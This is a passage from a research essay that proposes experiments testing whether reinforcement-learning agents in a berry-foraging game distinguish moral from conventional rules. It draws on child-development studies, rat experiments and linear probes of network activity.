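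The two middle rows also test Turiel's account against the counting account. On Turiel's account, seeing the victim get hurt is enough, so agents should apply the rule about harm in a new group even if only one group enforced it. If generality came from agreement alone, they should apply the harmless universal rule there just as readily as the harmful one. Agents could use both kinds of information, as people may.

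### Keeping a rule and imposing it

A traveler can keep a rule without expecting the locals to follow it. *Young children think you can opt out of social-conventional but not moral practices* (Josephs and Rakoczy, 2016) describes an earlier study by Hussar and Harris in which children aged six to ten applied a standard only to people who had adopted it. They blamed a person for eating meat only if she was a vegetarian for moral reasons, and thought it was okay for someone who had made no such commitment.

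An agent that avoids blue berries in its new group but never fires at a neighbor for eating one resembles that vegetarian. Turiel asks whether the act would be wrong for the people who live in the other place, so what the agent does to its neighbors is better evidence than what it eats. Both measures are necessary because they can differ in either direction. An agent might also punish harmful acts that it commits itself, if it has learned that hitting marked agents brings a reward.

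The marks and the reward for hitting a marked agent should therefore stay the same for both violations after the move. As in the earlier test of sanctioning, the reward should only offset the penalty for firing. The agent will probably fire at some marked neighbors out of habit, so only a difference in how it treats the two kinds of violator is evidence about generality.

Even an agent that cares about its new neighbors may not punish them. With a weight of 0.5, as calculated earlier, it gains from punishing only if doing so prevents at least nine harmful acts. A visitor that expects to leave soon, or has found the locals slow to learn, does better not to punish. It would follow the harm rule without enforcing it on others, so classifying it as indifferent to harm would be a mistake.

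An audience could distort the results the other way. Moss et al. (2025) propose that people signal how tolerant they are of disagreement through their judgments about whether moral claims are objectively true. Among agents that choose their partners, punishing a stranger in public could be a similar signal and might attract partners who dislike harm. To rule this out, the experimenter should run the test without bystanders or partner choice.

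Agents in the Classifier Norm Model learn what to punish from their group's public record of sanctions, so the experimenter would also have to decide whether an agent learns from the new group's record after it moves. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that such records could help agents adapt to local customs, such as driving patterns that differ between cities. An agent that learns from the fifth group's record will come to approve of eating both berries, while one that keeps its old classifier will go on disapproving of both. Because the experimenter's choice would largely determine what the agent sanctions, this agent is a poor subject for the test unless its designers change how it learns to disapprove.

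### Protest at outsiders

Psychologists have tested, without interviews, whether children enforce norms on outsiders as well as on members of their own group. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, tested 64 three-year-olds, 16 in each of four conditions. The child, an experimenter and a puppet named Max wore matching bracelets and called themselves "Daxos." A second puppet, Henri, wore a bracelet of another color, spoke with a French accent and said he was a "Fendi" from far away.

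In the game conditions, the experimenter showed the child how to do something pointless, such as using a suction cup to push a block across a board into a gutter. One of the puppets then got the block into the gutter by tilting the board. In the harm conditions, the experimenter made something, such as a drawing, and the puppet destroyed it. The experimenter had turned away and was writing, so the child had to decide whether to step in. Each child saw four such events and got one point for each one they protested.

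| Violation | Average protest against a member of the child's group | Average protest against an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Game rule | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Game rule, follow-up with 32 other children | 2.06 | 0.75 |
| Destroying someone's work | 1.81 | 1.75 |

Children let Henri, the outsider puppet, play the game his own way but objected when he destroyed things, much as Turiel would predict. They corrected both puppets equally often for using a tool in a way that couldn't work, so shyness toward Henri doesn't explain the difference. The follow-up dropped the foreign accent and also the phrase "We do it like this!", since the phrase might have suggested that the game belonged to the child's own group. Children still treated the two puppets differently when they broke the game's rules.

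The evidence that the two kinds of rule differ is weaker than the table suggests. Schmidt and colleagues compared the puppets separately for each kind of violation. A rough calculation from their published averages and standard deviations puts the gap between puppets about 1.2 points higher for game rules than for harm, with a standard error of 0.7. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The follow-up strengthens the result for games but did not repeat the harm conditions.

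The experiment also reverses the move in the proposed test, because the child stays at home and the stranger visits. Agents could take the same test without a fifth group. The experimenter would program a stranger with another group's badge to enter the training group and eat the forbidden berries, then compare how often the trained agents fired at the stranger and at a familiar violator. An agent that took rules to belong to a place rather than to the people who live there could pass one test and fail the other.

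The victim was always the experimenter, who belonged to the child's own group, no matter who destroyed the drawing. Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether children would step in as readily for an outsider. Some human moral rules apply only within the group. Partington and colleagues cite a report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, considered it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers.

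An agent could have the same limitation. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to members of its old groups and zero to everyone else. After the move, once the agent learns that nobody punishes eating the harmful berry, the berry is worth the full 2 points to it, so it eats the berry and fails the test of generality. At home, it would still have a reason to stop a stranger from harming a familiar neighbor, just as the three-year-olds objected to Henri. To tell limited concern from general concern, the experimenter has to vary the victim's group as well as the violator's.

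### How an agent can tell that it has moved

Henri's bracelet, accent and introduction made it obvious that he was an outsider. Agents need similar cues, such as a floor pattern for each group and a colored badge on each member. Without them, an agent that arrives in the fifth group may mistake it for the first. If the agent is 95 percent sure that it is still in the first group, it will need 18 blue berries to be eaten without punishment before it changes its mind about eating them, compared with 2 if it recognizes the group as new.

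Speed of adaptation therefore partly measures how clear the cue is. It helps to record the agent's behavior on arrival, before it has eaten anything, and again after several thousand opportunities to eat. The first record shows what the agent expects from an unfamiliar group, and the second shows which berries it avoids after ample evidence that the locals don't punish eating them. A learner that counts could explain a difference between the harmful and the harmless berry that appears on arrival and then fades, but a difference that persists needs another explanation.

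An unfamiliar floor can also disrupt the behavior of a network trained on only four, and the agent may then leave every berry alone. Training with many floor patterns would make this less likely, and the experimenter could check that the agent still eats permitted berries as usual. The experimenter could also change the floor and the badges separately to find out whether the agent associates rules with places or with companions.

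A newcomer could also pick up the moral pattern by imitation if the locals eat blue berries but rarely touch the harmful one. To prevent this, the locals should eat both at the same rate. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents would have a different problem, because they assume that everyone shares a single set of rules. Seeing the locals eat blue berries would make such an agent less confident in the rule against eating them everywhere, including in its original group.

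### Opting out

People can also leave a practice without going anywhere, by announcing that they have stopped. A chess player who does this may build a tower out of the pieces, but no such announcement exempts anyone from the rule against hitting. Josephs and Rakoczy tested whether three-year-olds understand this difference. Half of the 48 children watched a puppet break the rules of a game, and the other half watched it destroy someone's work.

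In one version of the game, players had to fold red paper and tear up yellow paper. The puppet said either that it would play or that it didn't want to play and would rather make red snippets, and then tore up the red paper. In the matching harm condition, the puppet said either that it would put away a picture the experimenter had painted or that it would rather make snippets, and then tore up the picture. Each child saw every combination twice, once with paper and once with clay, so protest scores ran from 0 to 2.

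For the game, average protest fell from 0.92 when the puppet had agreed to play to 0.55 when it had opted out, a statistically significant drop. For the destroyed work, protest fell from 0.71 to 0.54, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Josephs and Rakoczy conclude that children let people opt out of conventions but not of moral rules.

These scores only weakly support that conclusion. After the puppet opted out, children protested almost equally often in the two conditions. Scores dropped only 0.20 more for the game than for the destroyed work, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.23 for that difference. The details of the protests support the conclusion better. Children objected to the announcement itself when it threatened someone's picture, but hardly ever when it concerned the game. When they protested after the puppet had opted out of the moral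 task, they always objected to the destruction. In the game, they tended to complain about where the puppet put the pieces, which it had not mentioned in its announcement, though this tendency was not statistically significant.

Agents that can't make announcements could opt out by taking off their group's badge. During training, programmed enforcers would punish badge-wearers for eating harmless practice berries and ignore anyone without a badge. The learners, which also carry beams, could learn this exemption by watching. Every agent that ate the harmful berry or the harmless test berry during training would wear a badge, so the learners would never see whether the exemption covered the rules against eating them.

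In the test, a programmed neighbor removes its badge in view of a learner and then eats one of the two berries. If the learner fires at the neighbor for eating the harmful berry but not for eating the harmless one, it has treated group membership as relevant only to the harmless-berry rule. The neighbor stays in the same place with the same companions, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain the result. As a check, the neighbor should also remove its badge and eat a practice berry. A learner that still fires at it has not learned what removing the badge means.

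## Letting agents choose how hard to punish to test seriousness

A child can call one act a little wrong and another very wrong. Agents in the existing games can't grade a punishment this way, because their beams have only one strength. A hit always takes 35 points in the berry game that Köster and colleagues built, and 10 in the altar game. The cleaning game that Vinitsky and colleagues used is slightly closer, since a second hit does more damage than the first. In all three games, agents can treat one violation as worse than another only by punishing it more often. A test of seriousness needs to let agents choose how severe each punishment is. The design here is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

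### A beam with several settings

The new beam has four settings, which take 5, 12, 25 or 50 points from the target. The punisher loses a tenth as many points, or none if it lets the violator go. As before, each kind of violation leaves its own mark.

The punisher's reward matters more than the list of severity settings. If every hit on a marked agent earned a flat 15 points, agents would learn to use the weakest setting, because they would give up the least for the same reward. If the reward rose faster with severity than the amount they gave up, they would learn to use the strongest. Either way, the experimenter's choice of reward would determine the severity. Bounties also give agents that live on them a reason to keep their sanctions too weak to work, because those agents lose income when violators reform.

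Agents should therefore get no reward for a hit in itself. They will then give up reward to punish only if the punishment affects their own reward in some other way, such as by changing how often they become victims. But nobody gains when a neighbor stops eating harmless berries, so agents probably wouldn't enforce the rule against eating them, and the experimenter would learn little about how harshly they punish violations.

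One repair is to give every enforcer the same small stake in both rules, for example by taking 1 point from it whenever another agent breaks either one. The harmless berry is then no longer strictly harmless, but enforcers lose the same amount whichever berry is eaten, so the victim's loss is still the only difference between the two. The experiment is worth running both with and without this stake.

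### Three measurements

The simplest measurement is the average sanction for each rule:

average sanction = points taken from violators ÷ violators that came within range.

Because unpunished violators count as zero, this average mixes how often an agent punishes with how hard. An agent that takes 12 points from every violator scores about the same as one that takes 25 points from half of them, and the second agent may just have poor aim. The experimenter should report the share of violators hit and the average size of a hit separately.

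The second measurement is the highest price an agent will pay to punish. The experimenter fixes the sanction at 12 points and raises the price of firing until the agent stops. Suppose a selfish agent in a group of eight expects each hit to prevent five harmful acts. Each prevented act saves it 6/7 of a point on average, as calculated earlier, so each hit saves it about 4.3 points. It should pay up to that much to punish the harmful violation, and nothing to punish the harmless one if it has no stake in the rules. The current price has to appear on the agent's screen during training, or the agent can't respond to a new price until it has paid it many times.

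The third is how the sanction changes as the harm rises. Measuring this requires several harmful berries that take different amounts from a neighbor, such as 2, 4, 6, 12 and 24 points. Dividing the increase in the sanction by the increase in harm gives a slope.

These measurements have counterparts in interviews with children. Tisak and colleagues first asked children whether an act was okay. Those who said it wasn't then pointed to drawings that stood for "a little wrong", "medium wrong" and "very wrong". An agent's decision to fire corresponds to the first step, and its choice of setting to the second. The children also said which of two wrongdoers was naughtier, one who had hit another child or one who had drunk juice from a bowl. For agents, the experimenter could place two marked violators within range and allow a single shot. This comparison works even when both violations draw the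 strongest beam and their average sanctions are therefore the same.

### Severity as deterrence

An agent may punish one violation more heavily because that violation is harder to prevent. If breaking a rule gains a selfish agent g points and draws a sanction of s points with probability p, the sanction deters it only if ps is greater than g. The sanction must therefore exceed

g/p.

To deter a violation that gains the violator 2 points, a punishment must exceed 10 points if enforcers catch one violation in five, and 40 if they catch one in twenty. The victim's loss does not affect this minimum.

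| Violation | Neighbor's loss | Violator's gain | Chance of punishment | Sanction must exceed | Cheapest setting that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful berry, eaten in the open | 6 | 2 | 1 in 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Harmless berry, eaten in the open | 0 | 2 | 1 in 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Harmless berry, well hidden | 0 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Harmless berry with a higher reward | 0 | 4 | 1 in 5 | 20 | 25 |

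An enforcer with an equal stake in both rules may therefore use its strongest beam on an agent that ate a harmless berry in secret. Transit companies fine fare dodgers many times the ticket price for a similar reason. A researcher who measured seriousness by the severity of punishment would conclude that these agents treat secret berry-eating as more serious than robbing a neighbor.

Deterrence can reverse the order that Turiel's children usually gave. Suppose potential violators have an other-regarding weight of 0.2. The harmful berry is then worth 0.8 points to them before any sanction, so a sanction above 0.8/0.2 = 4 points is enough to deter them. The 5-point setting prevents the harmful act, while preventing the harmless one still takes 12. An efficient enforcer would therefore punish harm more lightly in a population whose members care a little about one another.

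The control makes temptation and detection equal for the two rules, as with the matched berries described earlier, and varies only the harm. Temptation is easy to equalize, but detection is harder because the learners decide where to look, and an agent that watches for thieves will catch more of them. To help equalize detection, the environment can mark one violation in five at random, regardless of the berry, and leave the rest invisible.

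Even then, the enforcers can ignore a mark. If they hit only half the agents marked for eating the harmless berry, the real chance of punishment falls to one in ten, and deterrence requires more than 20 points. Lax enforcement of the arbitrary rule could therefore make its few punishments harsher. The experimenter should calculate the actual rate of punishment for each rule and compare severity only where the rates are similar. A further version could vary detection, making it easy to catch agents eating some of the harmful and harmless berries and hard to catch them eating others. Sanctions that rise with the difficulty of detection would suggest that the enforcers punish to deter, whereas a response to harm would make sanctions rise with the neighbor's loss.

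Some agents may also choose a strong beam because a weak one is easy to miss. An agent that constantly gains and loses small amounts may not connect a 5-point loss with the berry it has just eaten. Vinitsky and colleagues compare sanctions to honking at another driver, and note that a driver may add a rude gesture to make the meaning clear. Choosing a strong beam for clarity would raise sanctions for both rules, so it would distort the size of each sanction more than the comparison between the rules.

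### Raising the harm in steps

An agent that punishes because of harm may not punish more harmful violations more severely, even when the violations are equally tempting and equally likely to be detected. Three simple enforcers show why. Assume that a sanction of at least 12 points prevents five further violations, a weaker one prevents none, and the enforcers have no stake in the rules themselves.

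| Neighbor's loss | Selfish enforcer | Enforcer with w = 0.5 | Enforcer that aims for twice the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 50 |

The selfish enforcer loses 1.2 points when it makes a hit that works. It recovers those points once the neighbor's loss exceeds about 1.7 points, and beyond that a larger loss gives the enforcer no reason to use a stronger beam.

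The enforcer with a weight of 0.5 also counts half of the 12 points it takes from the violator, so it treats each hit as a loss of 7.2 points. It counts half of what the violator would have gained from later violations too. Punishing is worthwhile for this agent only when the neighbor loses more than about 4.3 points. It therefore tolerates small harms that a selfish agent would punish, so leniency in a population doesn't necessarily mean indifference.

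Only the third enforcer's sanctions keep rising with the harm. But a rising curve would not prove that an agent works this way, because real deterrence is rarely all-or-nothing. Suppose instead that a sanction of s points prevents the five violations with probability 1 − e^(−s/10), and that the enforcer can choose any strength. A selfish enforcer that might be the victim one time in seven then does best with

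s = 10 × ln(5h/7),

where h is the neighbor's loss. That comes to about 15 points when the neighbor loses 6, 21 when it loses 12, and 28 when it loses 24. The sanctions rise because larger losses make it worth paying for more certainty, even though this agent cares only about its own reward.

It would help separate these motives if, in some episodes, the violator left for good after the hit and there were no bystanders to learn from it. The agents would need practice with such departures involving other berries, so that they knew what a departure meant. A hit would then prevent no later violations, and both the selfish enforcer and the one with a weight of 0.5 would do better to save their points. If agents kept spending points on punishment, and spent more after greater harm, they would be punishing out of habit or from an acquired motive that no longer depended on the consequences. Separating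 those two would take a longer test, in which a habit should weaken as the agent keeps spending points for no benefit.

Evidence from people suggests that how steeply sanctions rise with the extent of a violation may be more informative than the average sanction. In three studies, Rottman and Young (2019) asked 426 adults to judge harmful acts and violations of purity (acts that people find contaminating or degrading). They varied the "dosage" of each act using the same words in both domains, such as "occasionally" and "regularly" or "millimeter" and "centimeter". Dosage affected judgments of harm more than judgments of impurity. Participants gave up nothing to make these judgments, so the result doesn't show how much they would have sacrificed to punish anyone.

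The berry game could use this method if both forbidden berries came in several sizes. Every berry would still be worth 2 points to the eater, since a larger reward would require a larger deterrent. Larger harmful berries would take more from the neighbor, while harmless berries would take nothing at any size. If sanctions rose with size for both berries, the agents would be responding to how big the violation looked. If sanctions rose only for the harmful berry, that would be better evidence that the neighbor's loss mattered.

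The enforcer also has to be able to see the loss. Yucel and colleagues cite earlier work in which four-year-olds judged unfair sharing more severely when its harmful consequences were made more salient. An agent that never sees what happens to a victim may impose the same sanction for every harmful berry because it can't tell them apart.

### Serious conventions and minor wrongs

Most of the classic interviews compared a fairly serious moral offense with a fairly mild breach of convention, so a child could have answered the questions about authority by considering only how bad each act was. Tisak and Turiel (1988), in *Variation in seriousness of transgressions and children's moral and conventional concepts*, varied seriousness separately from whether the transgression was moral or conventional, so a minor moral offense could be compared with a major conventional one. Stich's example of the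 pajamas and the stolen pencil makes the same kind of comparison. Tisak and colleagues cite the 1988 study as one of those that led them to expect children to say that no authority may permit a moral transgression.

These findings suggest that children's answers about authority don't simply follow how bad they think an act is. Yucel and colleagues report that four-year-olds rate unequal sharing, unlike hitting, as no more serious than a breach of convention. Researchers in Turiel's tradition count unfairness as a moral matter, so a test based on seriousness alone would misclassify it as conventional.

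Feelings about an act can also make people judge it more serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by the philosopher Shaun Nichols about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. People who were easily disgusted rated such disgusting violations as more serious than other people did. But their ratings may still reflect perceived harm. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had negatively affected anyone, 71 percent said it had affected the other guests.

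People also punish to protect the person they are punishing. Catron and Masters (1993), in *Mothers' and children's conceptualizations of corporal punishment*, asked preschoolers, fifth graders and their mothers whether corporal punishment was acceptable for violations of social rules, violations of moral precepts and dangerous acts. A parent might punish a child severely for running into the road without thinking the child had wronged anyone.

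An agent with a weight of 0.5 could do the same in the original berry game. By the earlier estimate, an agent that eats the poisonous berry loses about 18 points overall. Preventing one such mistake in a later episode is therefore worth 9 points to this enforcer, more than the 7.2 points it loses by imposing a 12-point hit. It would punish a neighbor for poisoning itself but ignore one that took 4 points from another agent.

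Severity should therefore carry little weight in deciding whether agents treat a rule as moral. A steeper slope for harm, with detection and temptation equal, would support a classification based on authority independence and generality, but it couldn't replace the test for either. A population might punish secret eating of the harmless berry with its strongest beam, yet drop that rule once it was removed from the altar and keep the rule against harm. That population would still have drawn Turiel's distinction, even though it punished the conventional violation more severely than the moral one.

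## Testing whether harm is the reason when agents cannot give reasons

Turiel used children's justifications as evidence of where their judgments came from, because the other criteria could not show this. A child might think hitting is wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher says, only because her parents repeatedly told her so. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, retells Turiel's exchange with a five-year-old boy who thought hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it harms other children. The same boy thought going naked on a warm day would be fine if the rules permitted it.

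Some researchers base the distinction on these reasons. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood, whom Sackris discusses, separates moral from conventional judgments by the grounds people give for them. Blair, Marsh and colleagues argue in *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* that a transgression counts as conventional when people think it has no victim. They cite Smetana's finding that whether people treated abortion as a moral or a conventional matter depended on whether they thought it had a victim.

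An agent without language can't say why it objects to an act, and even people's stated reasons are unreliable evidence. But a reason such as "because it hurts" implies predictions that an experimenter can test. If the act stopped hurting anyone, the objection should weaken, and if a harmless act began to hurt somebody, an objection should appear.

Three proposed interventions on the berry game would test whether harm is an agent's reason for avoiding an act. The numbers are illustrative, and lost reward again stands in for harm. The table compares an agent that avoids an act because a neighbor loses points with one that avoids it only because it expects punishment.

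| What the experimenter does | Harm-tracking agent | Sanction-tracking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the harmful berry harmless, but keeps its color, its mark and the punishment for eating it | Becomes easier to tempt | Doesn't change |
| Introduces a new berry that harms a neighbor and that nobody has ever punished | Leaves it | Eats it |
| Makes a permitted berry harmful halfway through | Stops eating it | Keeps eating it |

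The agents must be able to see the harm, so a neighbor that loses points flickers for a moment.

### Taking the harm away

Suppose eating the red berry has always taken 6 points from a neighbor but now takes none, while programmed enforcers punish eating it as before. Eating it is still worth −5 points to a selfish agent. For an agent that gives its neighbor's losses a weight of 0.5, the value rises from −8 to −5. Both agents still avoid the berry, so counting violations would not show which one gives weight to harm.

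The experimenter can measure the change by raising the reward for eating the berry until the agent eats it. The agent does so when the reward exceeds ps + wh, the expected sanction plus the weighted harm.

| Agent | Gives in above, while the berry harms | Gives in above, once it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 7 points | 7 points |
| w = 0.2 | 8.2 points | 7 points |
| w = 0.5 | 10 points | 7 points |

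If agents will eat a red berry for a smaller reward once the harm is removed, then the harm was part of the reason they avoided it. The agents need training with rewards that vary, perhaps shown by dots on the berry. They also need a way to learn that the harm has stopped, since an agent that never eats red berries won't find out by itself. Programmed neighbors can eat some in front of it.

The same change can also test sanctioning if some learners carry beams. Agents that eat the red berry still get their mark, so a learner that fires at red-berry marks out of habit will keep firing, while one that fired because of the victim's loss should stop.

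If the behavior doesn't change when the harm is removed, the result is harder to interpret, because a habit can outlast the concern that produced it. According to the review *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, rats that had learned to free trapped cagemates opened the restrainers just as often and as quickly when the restrainers were empty. The rats may have cared about their cagemates at first and kept opening the restrainers out of habit.

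### A new berry that nobody has punished

In 1985, Smetana ran a version of the second intervention on people, using a nonsense word for the act. As Blair and colleagues describe it, participants treated "dool" as a moral transgression if they heard that X had done dool and made Y cry, and as a conventional one if they heard that X had done dool and the teacher had told him off. Because the word was new to them, participants could judge the act only by its consequences.

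The berry version uses two new colors. Eating a purple berry takes 6 points from a neighbor, but nobody punishes it. Eating an orange berry harms nobody, but the enforcers punish it at the usual rate. The agent first watches programmed neighbors eat several of each, then gets its own chance. A sanction-tracking agent eats purple berries and leaves orange ones. An agent with a weight of 0.5 leaves both, because losing 35 points also lowers its reward. The two agents therefore differ only on the purple berries.

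Freezing the agent's weights matters here because an agent with w = 0.5 that keeps learning will give up purple berries anyway, since each one is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to it. If it starts by expecting 2 points and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward −1 after each bite, it stops after 11 bites, having learned only about one more color. A frozen agent that avoids purple after merely watching must have learned something during training about neighbors' losses in general, which is much closer to having a concept of harm.

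The agent could hardly learn this from one example, because a single harmful berry that is red and flickers gives it as much reason to attribute the harm to the redness as to the flicker. Training therefore needs many harmful berries of different colors.

Adding them creates another problem. If training includes eight harmful berries and the enforcers punish agents for eating any of them, a selfish agent can learn that whatever makes a neighbor flicker is probably forbidden. Under the counting rule from the test of generality, the chance that a new harmful berry is forbidden is 9/10, so eating it is worth 2 − 7 × 0.9 = −4.3 points. The agent has a working concept of harm but uses it to avoid punishment. It leaves the purple berry alone because it expects to be punished, even though nobody has ever been punished for eating one.

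The remedy is to make harm useless for predicting punishment. Training could include eight harmful berries and eight harmless ones, with one berry of each kind forbidden. The counting rule then gives any new berry a 2/10 chance of being forbidden. Before seeing any evidence about whether a new berry is punished, a selfish agent therefore expects 2 − 1.4 = +0.6 points from it, whether or not it harms anyone. The agent with a weight of 0.5 expects 0.6 − 3 = −2.4 points from a harmful one. To preserve these expectations, the test should pair the purple berry with an unpunished harmless one and give the agent the same evidence about both.

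### A permitted berry that turns harmful

In the third intervention, the agent chooses between green and yellow berries. Both are permitted and worth 2 points, and nobody punishes either choice. The experimenter records which color the agent prefers, then makes choosing that color take 6 points from a neighbor. An agent that tracks only sanctions has no reason to switch.

This test has a practical advantage over removing an old harm, because an agent that eats a berry all day finds out at once that the berry has changed. It also compares each agent with its own earlier behavior, so a liking for green doesn't affect the result.

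Offering an alternative makes the test more sensitive as well. When the only choice was between eating the harmful berry and going without, an agent needed a weight above 1/3 to leave it. When an equally good berry is available, any weight above zero gives it a reason to switch. If the harmful berry is worth g₁ and the harmless one g₀, the agent switches when

wh > g₁ − g₀.

An experimenter can therefore measure w by raising g₁. If an agent gives up a harmful berry worth 4 points for a harmless one worth 2, but won't give up a harmful berry worth 6, its w is between 1/3 and 2/3.

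An agent might avoid an action because a sudden change follows it, even if the change harms no one. In a control condition, eating the preferred berry should make a nearby bush, rather than a neighbor, flicker. If the agents avoid the berry in this condition too, they are avoiding flickers rather than harm.

### Rats that gave up a preferred lever

Neuroscientists have run this last design on animals. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press either of two levers for a sucrose pellet. One lever was stiffer, and most rats came to prefer one lever over the other. The next day, pressing the preferred lever still produced a pellet but also gave a rat in the adjoining compartment a one-second electric shock. The experimenters tested whether the first rat would change levers over three days, with 20 free choices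 a day.

Two control groups made the result easier to interpret. In one, no rat got any shocks after the baseline day. In the other, the neighbors got the same sequences of shocks that had led the strongest switchers in the main group to change levers, but the timing did not depend on which lever the first rat pressed. Other groups differed in the reward and the rats' histories. The table shows how many rats significantly reduced their use of the preferred lever.

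| Group | Rats | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks the neighbor | 24 | 9 |
| No shocks | 14 | 1 |
| Shocks unrelated to the lever | 8 | 0 |
| Neighbor is a stranger | 12 | 2 |
| Harmful lever gives 2 pellets, the other 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Harmful lever gives 3 pellets, the other 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Lever-pressing rat has never been shocked itself | 14 | 2 |

As a group, rats in the main condition moved away from the harmful lever, and so did rats paired with strangers. Rats whose neighbors got unrelated shocks did not switch, although those neighbors froze and called about as much, so being near a distressed neighbor wasn't enough to cause the switch. This comparison rests on eight animals and only just reaches significance (p = 0.04). The pellets serve the same purpose as the berry prices. Rats gave up one extra pellet to avoid shocking a neighbor, but not two.

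Most of the 24 rats didn't switch, which an average would hide. Agents trained from different random starting points may vary as much, so an experimenter should report how many populations changed as well as the mean change. Habit also mattered. Another 21 rats, given about 480 extra trials to develop a strong preference, showed no significant switching as a group once the shocks began. An agent trained for millions of steps on a permitted berry may be just as unlikely to switch, so the experimenter should introduce the harm at several points in training.

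The review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later replication by Hess and colleagues in which the harmless lever gave no food, so rats had to give up more food to avoid causing harm. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks for food than males did, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

No other rat punished the rats for pressing the lever, so sanctions can't explain the result. But Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't show altruism. A shocked rat squeals and jumps, and a rat that has been shocked itself may find those signals unpleasant or take them as a warning about its own safety. It could change levers to make them stop, just as rats change levers to avoid loud noises and bright lights. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since rats with no experience of shocks mostly carried on pressing.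 (It doesn't prove it. A rat that has never been shocked may also have less idea of what is happening to its neighbor.)

### Escaping the signal or preventing the harm

The same objection applies to the flicker. An agent might avoid the harmful berry because it has learned to dislike flickering, without considering the points its neighbor loses.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues note that some people help because watching suffering distresses them, while others help even when they don't have to watch. This suggests a test in which the agent can give up 0.5 points for a screen that hides its neighbor. The table gives the value of eating a harmful berry that is worth 2 points and goes unpunished. The second agent loses 3 points whenever it sees a flicker.

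| Agent | Screen open | Screen closed | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | +2 | +1.5 | Eats, and doesn't bother with the screen |
| Dislikes the flicker | −1 | +1.5 | Closes the screen and eats |
| w = 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Leaves the berry |

Without the screen, the last two agents would behave identically. The test works only if the agents have learned from practice that a neighbor behind the screen still loses points. A designer could easily overlook that an agent with w = 0.5 will also close the screen if the program calculates the neighbor's loss from what the agent can see.

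The screen-closing agent may still be relevant to morality, because in one well-known theory children start out much like it. James Blair proposed in the 1990s that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism," modeled on the way some social animals stop attacking when an opponent shows submission. Sad and frightened faces set off the mechanism, which raises arousal and attention and usually makes a person freeze. A child who hits someone and sees the victim cry associates the hitting with that reaction. After enough such experiences, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant by itself. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* reports evidence for the first step, that a sad face can stop a child's aggression.

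Blair and colleagues explain conventions by a separate system that responds to other people's anger. A child avoids talking in class because she expects the teacher to get angry. If the teacher permits talking, she no longer expects anger and no longer thinks talking is wrong. In this respect she is much like a sanction-tracking agent. On this theory, an ordinary child does both kinds of tracking, and Turiel's distinction reflects which kind an act triggers.

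An agent could be built this way, with one part that predicts neighbors' flickers and another that predicts beams. But something has to make the flickers unpleasant. If the designer subtracts points for them, the agent again has the other-regarding weight, now attached to a signal. The more interesting case is a selfish agent that learns that flickers predict its own losses, as the rats that had been shocked may have learned about squeals.

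The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised two objections to the mechanism. It didn't explain conventional judgments, a gap the anger system was meant to fill, and it would count too many things as wrong. An earthquake causes distress, and people think it is bad, but they don't think it did anything wrong. The berry game can test the second objection with a storm that takes 6 points from a random agent and makes it flicker. An agent that has only learned to fire when another agent flickers will shoot whoever is nearby, while one that responds to harmful acts should not fire.

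The human evidence for Blair's theory is mixed. The theory predicts that psychopaths, who respond weakly to others' distress, should fail to separate moral from conventional transgressions. In Blair's small sample they did fail, but *Psychopaths and blame* points out that they judged all transgressions unacceptable even with permission. People indifferent to suffering might have been expected to treat hitting like talking in class, as something permission makes acceptable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* notes that some studies using standard moral dilemmas found no impairment in judgments about harming victims. According to Sackris, researchers were abandoning the violence inhibition mechanism by the mid-2000s. The mechanism is more useful here as a design for an agent than as a settled account of children's moral judgments.

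### Looking inside the network

An experimenter can record everything that happens inside an agent, which Turiel could not do with a child. At each step, the agent's network turns what the agent sees into a long list of numbers, its internal activity. The usual way to look for a concept in this activity is with a linear probe. The experimenter collects the activity from many scenes, labels each scene by whether a neighbor lost points, and fits a simple formula that predicts the label from the numbers. If the formula also works on scenes with unfamiliar berries, the network contains information about the neighbor's loss.

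In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted separate probes to language models for six moral themes, including care and harm, and compared the probes' directions. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The moral themes averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so they were distinct but had something in common. This result describes what the models represent, but doesn't show whether any of it affects their answers.

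In a learning agent, that gap could be very wide. A selfish agent has good reason to represent its neighbors' losses, because a neighbor that has just lost points may rush for the nearest berries, and an agent that can predict this will get there first. A probe would find "harm" in the selfish agent's network, perhaps more clearly than in the network of an agent that cared. The selfish control populations are useful here too, because if a probe works equally well on them, its success is not evidence that an agent is motivated by harm.

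To find out whether the information drives behavior, the experimenter has to change it. Let x be the list of numbers and v the direction that the probe found, scaled to length 1. Replacing x with

x′ = x − (x · v)v

removes whatever x contains along that direction and leaves the rest alone. If the neighbor's loss is what keeps an agent with w = 0.5 away from unpunished harmful berries, removing it should raise their apparent value from −1 to +2, and the agent should start eating them. Its treatment of the harmless berry shouldn't change. In a sanction-tracking agent, nothing should happen to either berry. The test has to run without punishment, since an expected sanction of 7 points would keep the agent away from both.

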